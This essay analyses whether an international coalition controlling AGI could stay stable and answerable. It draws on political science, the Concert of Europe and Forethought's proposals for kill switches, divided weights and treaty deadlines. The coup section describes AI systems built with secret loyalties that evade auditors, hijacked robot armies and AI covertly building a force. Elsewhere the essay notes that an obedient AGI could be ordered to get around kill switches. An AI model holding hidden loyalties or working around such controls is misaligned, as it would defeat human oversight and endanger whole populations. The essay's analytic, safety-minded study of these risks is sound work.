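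According to Svolik, a leader can become an autocrat in small steps. His allies can deter him only by threatening to overthrow him, and they hesitate to carry out that threat over a minor breach because the attempt might fail. Each unpunished breach makes the leader stronger and any later attempt to overthrow him riskier. Stalin started as first among equals, but eventually nobody near him could resist him. Svolik thinks this outcome is rare but will recur wherever these conditions hold. The leading member of an AGI coalition could follow the same path by keeping back some of the best chips, then delaying an inspection, then running an undeclared research programme. No single step would seem worth a war. A large membership may not help, since each ally would prefer that another take the risk of objecting.

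Secrecy can also ruin a coalition in which nobody cheats. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models a ruler who promises his allies a share of the proceeds of government. When a crisis leaves nothing to share, the allies cannot tell whether the ruler has stolen their portion, so they may turn against him even if he has been honest.

An AGI coalition could have the same trouble with computing power. Suppose one partner runs the data centres, and honest faults cause a shortfall in 10% of months. Before seeing a shortfall, another partner thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator has just begun diverting chips to a secret project, which would cause a shortfall every month. The partner should raise that estimate to 34% after one bad month and to 84% after two in a row. Yet over ten years, an honest operator has about a two-in-three chance of having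 two bad months in a row at least once. If inspectors could explain nine tenths of the honest faults, the chance of two unexplained shortfalls in a row would fall to about 1%.

Boix and Svolik find that regular meetings in bodies with clear rules, such as a politburo or a legislature, make ruling coalitions last longer. The rules limit what the ruler can hide, and everyone can see when he breaks them. But when power shifts far enough towards the ruler, his allies can no longer punish him for abandoning these institutions, so he does.

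Svolik's main example of success has since failed. His 2012 book argues that China's rules of collective leadership restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because two evenly balanced factions supported those rules, whereas Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping had too large a personal following for any rule to restrain them. In 2018, under Xi Jinping, China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency.

### The Concert of Europe

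In the Concert of Europe, great powers kept cooperating after they had won a war together, and jointly managed their neighbours. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in November 1815, after defeating Napoleon, to hold regular meetings on their common interests. They admitted France in 1818. No two of the five fought each other until 1854, and together they imposed settlements on weaker states, as when they arranged Belgium's independence from the Netherlands in the 1830s.

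The members of the Concert of Europe soon disagreed about what it was for. In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene against revolutions in other countries. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, refused to accept this, although he valued the alliance. The members of an AGI coalition could similarly disagree about what to tell the AGI to do. If Japan asked a jointly owned AGI for help in a clash over disputed islands and the other members voted no, Japan would have a reason to want its own AGI. An obedient AGI would not settle the argument, because the members would first need to agree on whose orders it should follow.

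Changes of leader further weakened the Concert. Castlereagh died in 1822, and his successor, George Canning, saw little value in the regular congresses. The revolutions of 1848 drove out Prince Metternich, who had run Austrian policy since before the Concert began. They also brought the future Napoleon III to power in France, and he wanted to undo the settlement of 1815. A government that joins a coalition has great difficulty committing its successors to it. Egorov and Sonin call succession an acute problem for any personal dictatorship, and democracies face the same problem at elections every few years.

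One member of the Concert also had a secret project. In July 1858, Napoleon III met the prime minister of Piedmont at Plombières and planned a war to drive Austria out of northern Italy. The war began the following year. Prussia's growing power then destroyed the balance. It defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and united Germany under its own king. The powers still held occasional conferences, and one in London helped to contain the Balkan wars of 1912–13. When Britain proposed another in July 1914, Germany turned it down.

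The theory of self-enforcing coalitions does not explain this history very well. If the five powers were roughly equal, three of them should have expelled the other two at once. They presumably held back because expelling a great power meant a European war, and they had just spent two decades fighting one. The members gradually stopped consulting one another instead. A coalition that controlled AGI could decay in the same way, through skipped inspections and exceptions that became habits. But it could tolerate fewer lapses, because a power that secretly left the agreement might gain a decisive strategic advantage, while ignoring the Concert gave a power no new weapon.

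### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's proposal for an international project aims to give the weaker members a threat that doesn't depend on their armies. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures are meant mainly to prevent the United States from defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres once the project had built AGI.

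The kill switch makes seizing the data centres less attractive, since a government that took them might find them disabled. Suppose the United States is entitled to 52% of the project's benefits and could take all of them by force. If the switches would destroy the benefits with probability *q*, seizure yields an expected 1 − *q* of the total, and the United States does better to share as long as *q* is above 48%. But a government might value sole control of AGI well above any share of the profits. If sole control were worth twice the total benefits of sharing, *q* would have to be above 74%.

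Several things determine *q*. The partners have to notice the defection in time, which secrecy makes harder. The switch has to work against people who physically hold the building and can rewire it, and there must be no usable copy of the AGI elsewhere. The switch also has to withstand the AGI, because a government planning to defect could order an obedient AGI to look for a way around it. And the allies have to be willing to use the switch. Japan or Britain might hesitate to shut down the systems of the country that defends it, particularly if its own economy had come to depend on them.

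The number of founders needed to throw the switch also matters. If one is enough, the threat is strong, but any founder could use it as blackmail, and a hostile state would need to bribe or hack only the most careless of the nine. If most of them must agree, Washington could keep the switch from being thrown by winning over a few.

Dividing the weights is meant to stop a member from running or altering the model alone. The United States would again need five partners, and any four founders could refuse. The division would also help against outside spies, since one stolen part would be useless. However, encryption most easily protects a file in storage. While a model is running, its weights are normally readable inside the chips, so the safeguard depends on hardware that can use the weights without letting the owner of the building copy them. The safeguard also has to cover training, when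 the company building the model would otherwise have all the weights. Even if all this worked, a member with enough chips and experienced researchers could train another model, so dividing the weights would delay that member only for as long as the new training run took.

These devices are therefore most effective early on, before any member can build a replacement or use an AGI to search for weaknesses. Svolik's "credible threat of force" would rest on equipment, giving New Zealand leverage over the United States that its armed forces could never provide. But the devices could not restore the balance once the leading member no longer needed the project.

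MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids fixing the permanent rules before anyone knows what AGI will be like. But it also puts the main negotiation in the period when the members' relative strength may be changing fastest, and a member that expected to pull ahead would want to delay the negotiation.

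### How a fragile coalition could become nearly permanent

The argument so far relies on a record in which every ruling group eventually lost power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could end that pattern. The past sources of instability they list include foreign intervention, ageing and death, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. They think an institution run by AGI could overcome all of these and pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

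*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could help an institution do three things it needs to do to last. First, the institution has to preserve its goals, which computers can do by keeping many copies of a file and using them to repair one another. Second, it has to apply those goals to situations its founders never imagined. A written constitution is a poor guide because it contains so little of what its writers thought. The forum version of the paper points out that AGI would allow entire minds to be preserved, possibly including human minds if scientists learned to emulate a brain on a computer. Later generations could then ask the founders what they meant. Third, the institution has to prevent disruption. AI officials and soldiers would not grow old, and they could check one another for changes in loyalty.

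Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the events that could have extremely persistent effects. It tentatively describes such events as fairly likely within our lifetimes.

Finnveden and his co-authors make their longest estimates conditional on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and giving it the means to defend itself. Their argument therefore covers what could happen after a coalition has solved the problems that Svolik and Acemoglu describe, and it gives little reason to think that a coalition would solve them. The two views are compatible if the risk of a break-up is high at first and then falls steeply. Suppose it is 10% a year for ten years and 0.01% a year after that. The coalition has only a 35% chance of surviving its first decade, but if it does, it has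 a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of less than one in a million.

Obedient AGI alone would probably not bring the risk down that far. It could help the members watch their populations and detect outside projects, but it would still follow its controllers, who could quarrel, die or order an attack on one another. To make the coalition permanent, the members would need an enforcer they could not overrule, like Consensus-1, and would have to build it while power among them was still balanced. If they waited too long, one member might defeat the others and build a more durable institution for itself.

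The prospect of permanence could also make the early years more dangerous. James Fearon argued in 1998 that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms before signing. A government can accept a poor share for five years if it expects to renegotiate. If AGI will enforce the division for thousands of years, a few percentage points could be worth a long delay or a serious risk of war, and every member would know that it could not improve its share once the AGI took over enforcement.

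## To whom a controlling coalition would answer

If a coalition lasted, outsiders could not easily remove it, so its conduct would depend on who could still hold it to account. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that even if engineers knew how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack political institutions to keep people from abusing it. He wants to ensure that no single person, company or government can abuse it.

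The members of a coalition could answer to one another, to their own citizens and to everyone else. The last column of the table uses rough population figures for 2026.

| | To one another | To their own citizens | People outside, with no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–Chinese condominium** | Strongly, while neither can disarm the other | Free elections in one country of two | 79% of the world |
| **Allied consortium** | Through vetoes and kill switches, if these work | Free elections in all nine founding countries | 91% |
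| **Hegemon** | No other controller to answer to | Depends on the state | 96% (United States) or 83% (China) |

The United States and China would be best placed to restrain each other, because each could punish the other for breaking their agreement. Their citizens would have less influence. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and Americans could replace theirs but could not change the agreement without Beijing's consent.

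In a consortium, voters could replace any of the nine governments, and newspapers in one country could expose what another country's government was hiding. But the project would keep much of its work secret, as the Five Eyes do, so voters could not punish a government for decisions they never heard about.

A hegemon would face only domestic checks. Those are the checks that obedient AGI weakens most.

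### When soldiers and officials refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Officials ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal does not always work. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors found other officers who would.

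Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls people's reluctance to cooperate with a ruler a crucial check on power that advanced AI could remove. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems loyal to one person did all these jobs, a strike would do the ruler little harm, and he could later replace even the people who had helped him.

Developers could train an AGI to refuse illegal orders, but somebody would have to set the limits of its obedience. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so they sometimes carry out an illegal order that could enable a coup. A legal limit also does little to restrain a controller who can rewrite the law.

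Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, explain the stakes using an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Liberty survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A society can leave the corridor by falling under a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses it, or by ending up with an "absent Leviathan" too weak to protect anyone. AGI could push a society in either direction, by letting a government watch people in real time and automate decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, or by giving private groups more power than a government can manage.

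Bullock and his co-authors cite research suggesting that factory employment favoured democracy, because industrial workers could organise more easily and were harder to suppress. An AGI that took over their jobs would presumably reverse this effect. Bullock and his co-authors also expect AGI to make it easier for citizens to organise, and think it could help representatives learn what voters want.

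They are writing about the balance within a country, but a controlling coalition would have the same problem on a larger scale. Denying AGI to everyone else would guard against the absent Leviathan, but it would also deprive society of a means of resisting the despotic one. Citizens could still use weaker AI, but it would protect them only if it could detect what the coalition's AGI was doing.

### How a small group could seize power

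Forethought traces the danger of a coup to AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. It describes four ways of using military AI to take over:

- A head of state orders a coup, and the army's robots put his orders above the law.
- The head of an AI company has a secret loyalty built into the systems that the army later buys.
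- Somebody with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes control of the army's robots.
- A small group has its AI secretly design and build a new force.

Only the last would work before the army had deployed autonomous weapons. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. AI could also help with an older kind of takeover by writing propaganda and finding weak points in a constitution.

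In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of a centralised American project gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because no other organisation has AI good enough to detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

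Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Developers should also have outsiders audit their models and secure their systems even against their own executives. Several independent bodies should have access to the best systems. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and nobody should control enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity.

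Several of these measures require more than one advanced developer. A coalition that banned frontier training outside its own project would leave the army without an independent supplier and the auditors without an equally capable AI. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. MacAskill's consortium could keep part of the protection by hiring two competing companies and using each one's models to audit the other's. If there were a coup in one member country, the other eight governments could still oppose it, though they would be relying on their kill switches if that country were the United States.

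### The case for democratic membership

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version of Forethought's note, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that a coalition of democracies should run the first AGI project if that project may become a world government. Part of their case is a deliberately simple model in which one democratic leader in five has authoritarian impulses. The chance of an attempt to make the project autocratic is then 20% if a single leader controls it, but 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if four leaders have to conspire.

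The voting rule provides more of the protection than the list of members does. If a major decision needs the votes of the United States and five of its eight partners, the chance that enough leaders to pass it are would-be autocrats is about 0.2%. If the United States can reach two thirds of the votes alone, as MacAskill's draft treaty might allow, the chance is 20% again.

The model also assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared crisis in which each leader has an 80% chance of turning authoritarian, while the overall average stays at 20%. The chance that all four would conspire is then about 2%, 13 times the original figure.

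MacAskill and Hadshar then argue that replacing one ruler with a democratic coalition would achieve much more than expanding that coalition to include the rest of the world. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The nine founding countries of MacAskill's consortium have roughly 760 million inhabitants, so the two gains would be 8.9 and 1.0 orders of magnitude.

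Counting in factors of ten makes sense if the goal is a diversity of moral views, as they say it is. They want at least some of the decision-makers to be thoughtful, and the others to have reason to compromise. As a group grows, each added person tends to bring less new variety. If one person in a thousand holds some view, a random group of 10,000 people will almost certainly include somebody who holds it.

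But the 760 million citizens of the nine founding countries are not a random sample of the world. None of those countries is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia, so their citizens could lack a view that 10,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would include. The argument supports a small assembly chosen from everywhere at least as well as it supports nine rich countries. The gain of 8.9 also comes from counting the people represented, but nine leaders would make the decisions, so it depends on elections continuing to restrain them.

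If the goal is to protect people from abuse, counting people is more appropriate than counting factors of ten. By that count, the first step would give 760 million people some means of defending themselves, and the second would give it to another 7.4 billion. MacAskill and Hadshar reply in part that most of the beings who matter have not been born yet and would have no vote under either arrangement. This is a reason to worry about both arrangements, but it does not justify excluding living people who can object.

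### Where the 64% comes from

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that a global democracy would be more likely to turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of strongman or military rule for their own country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31% did.

The source is almost certainly Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports 2023 surveys. The question and the number of countries match. MacAskill and Hadshar's footnote lists only 22 countries, in the same order as Pew's description of its telephone and face-to-face interviews. The two missing countries are the United States and Australia, which Pew surveyed through online panels and described separately.

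However, Pew does not report 64%. It reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with national figures from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. MacAskill and Hadshar may have weighted the countries by population. India has more than 40% of the people in the 24 countries, so with that weighting, India and Indonesia (77%) would contribute about 42 of the 64 points. The other 22 countries would then need to average about 44%, which is plausible. The 31% for likely members could also be a weighted average, in which case its match with Pew's median is a coincidence.

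On this reading, the contrast between 64% and 31% is largely due to India, which has held competitive elections for most of its independent history. Approval of strongman rule in a survey is also a poor measure of whether people want to abolish democracy. When Pew asked people in their own words how to improve their democracy, the share who suggested replacing it reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. Some people in the coalition's likely member countries also approve of these systems. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes approved of at least one of the two. In the United States, VOA reports, 26% approved of a strong leader and 15% of military rule.

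In another survey, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about world government, randomly varying the kind they described. International majorities rejected the idea only when the description was unspecific and each country counted equally. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*, overwhelming majorities in various countries supported a democratic world government that would tackle global problems. The respondents were not thinking about AGI, but the result counts against the fear that the world's people would bring authoritarian preferences to a global body.

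### People who have not consented

Most people would have no say in choosing any of these coalitions. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues point out in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that companies build advanced AI mainly in rich countries, while its effects may fall hardest on poorer ones with weak institutions. A well-run coalition might treat these countries kindly, but it would still rule them without their consent.

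MacAskill accepts part of this objection. In Forethought's proposal, he calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Nine governments are an improvement if the realistic alternative is one government deciding alone, but most of the world's population would still not have consented.

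His draft treaty makes further promises to countries in good standing, including a fair share of newly valuable resources and no use of AI for persecution. The coalition would judge which countries were in good standing, and outsiders could not appeal. Bengio observes that bargains last only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. Outsiders would therefore have to rely on the coalition's goodwill or on whatever resistance the middle powers could still organise.

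Two readers of MacAskill and Hadshar's note doubted that democratic membership would protect even the insiders. One feared that a global authority would be a single point of failure and wanted a system that could withstand many failures at once. The other pointed out that no democracy has been tested when officials could seize so much power so quickly.

### Who could enforce a time limit

Forethought argues for replacing MacAskill's interim treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Its reason is sensible, since people could design a much better world government after more thought and with AGI's help.

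People could dispute when the five years begin. The draft defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when it had arrived. A project could have AI far better than people at hacking and weapons design while robot plumbers still cost more than human ones. The project might then be able to dominate the world before the five years began, when the 2045 deadline would be the only limit on it.

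The draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and two thirds of the votes could change it. The original Intelsat's members hoped to replace their interim agreement by January 1970, but the permanent one did not take effect until February 1973. That delay was harmless because no member could use communications satellites to rule the others.

A story told by the Roman historian Livy is closer to the danger. In 451 BC, the Romans gave ten men supreme power to write down the laws. The next year they chose a second board of ten, which refused to step down when its term ended. The soldiers and common people withdrew from the city until the board resigned. Livy wrote more than four centuries later and the details are doubtful, but in his account the time limit could be enforced because soldiers could refuse to serve.

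An AGI coalition would need a substitute for those soldiers. It could require two thirds of the founders to approve decrypting the model weights each year, so that the project would stop unless they acted. This might protect weak members from a strong one, but it would not protect outsiders, because all the members would benefit from an extension. The coalition could give some of the keys to countries such as India and Brazil, but it would then be sharing the power it had set out to keep.

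### Fewer attacks or a worse tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan made the main argument against a single authority in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that the totalitarian governments of the last century fell because they lost wars, or because leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system. Richer and freer countries helped undermine that faith. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and AGI might also solve its succession problem.

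Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. These numbers are guesses from before modern AI. The members of a condominium or consortium would remain separate countries, so the risk should lie between 0.1% and 25%.

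People who fear proliferation reply that it would not keep the world divided. If Herd is right, proliferation ends when the most ruthless controller attacks and wins, which could produce the tyranny Caplan fears under the worst possible ruler. A coalition might then be safer than proliferation, even if it had a considerable chance of turning abusive.

The chance that an attack among rivals would lead to a permanent tyranny depends on the risk of attack. The next table uses the formula from the first section to give the chance of such a tyranny within ten years, assuming that half of all first attacks would leave the attacker in permanent control of the world. A single coalition would be the safer choice only if its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were lower.

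| Yearly risk of attack per controller | With 2 controllers | With 20 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 16% |

In MacAskill and Hadshar's model, a project under one leader has a 20% risk. Of the table's four cases, it would be the better choice only against 20 dangerous controllers (top right), and it compares badly with two cautious ones. A coalition with a working veto has a risk of about 0.2% and would be better in all four cases, although that figure assumes independence and excludes later changes of leader. The table also leaves out the people an attack would kill, which makes a single coalition look worse than it should.

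Some defenders of a monopoly think most people might live well under it even if a handful of officials held all the power. With AGI, giving everyone a good life would take very little of the world's wealth, so a few officials with mild goodwill might be enough. These officials could also threaten to retaliate against colleagues who tried to abandon the public. But that threat works only if several rulers can hurt one another, which is the danger a single coalition is supposed to remove. Under one ruler, everyone's welfare would depend on his continued goodwill.

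### A test case: the White House Accord

No government controls an AGI yet, but the companies closest to building one have recently had to decide how much outside checking to accept. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

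Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent outside evaluator, and have a committee of its board oversee the results. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the Accord does not specify a single testing method.

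At a meeting with US administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

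So the companies have let outsiders in, but on terms they largely set themselves. The public may not learn much from the arrangement either. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government was keeping private the rules it had worked out with the leading labs.

The Accord also addresses a different danger from the one in this section. It calls for companies to make sure that their models do not break into computers in unintended ways. An obedient AGI that helped its controller take over a country could pass that test, because it would be doing what the controller intended. The Accord imposes no comparable audit on the government, which could one day be the controller, and gives other countries no role. Amodei's offer to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees goes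 further, because they might notice a dangerous order as well as a faulty model, though they would have no power to stop the order.
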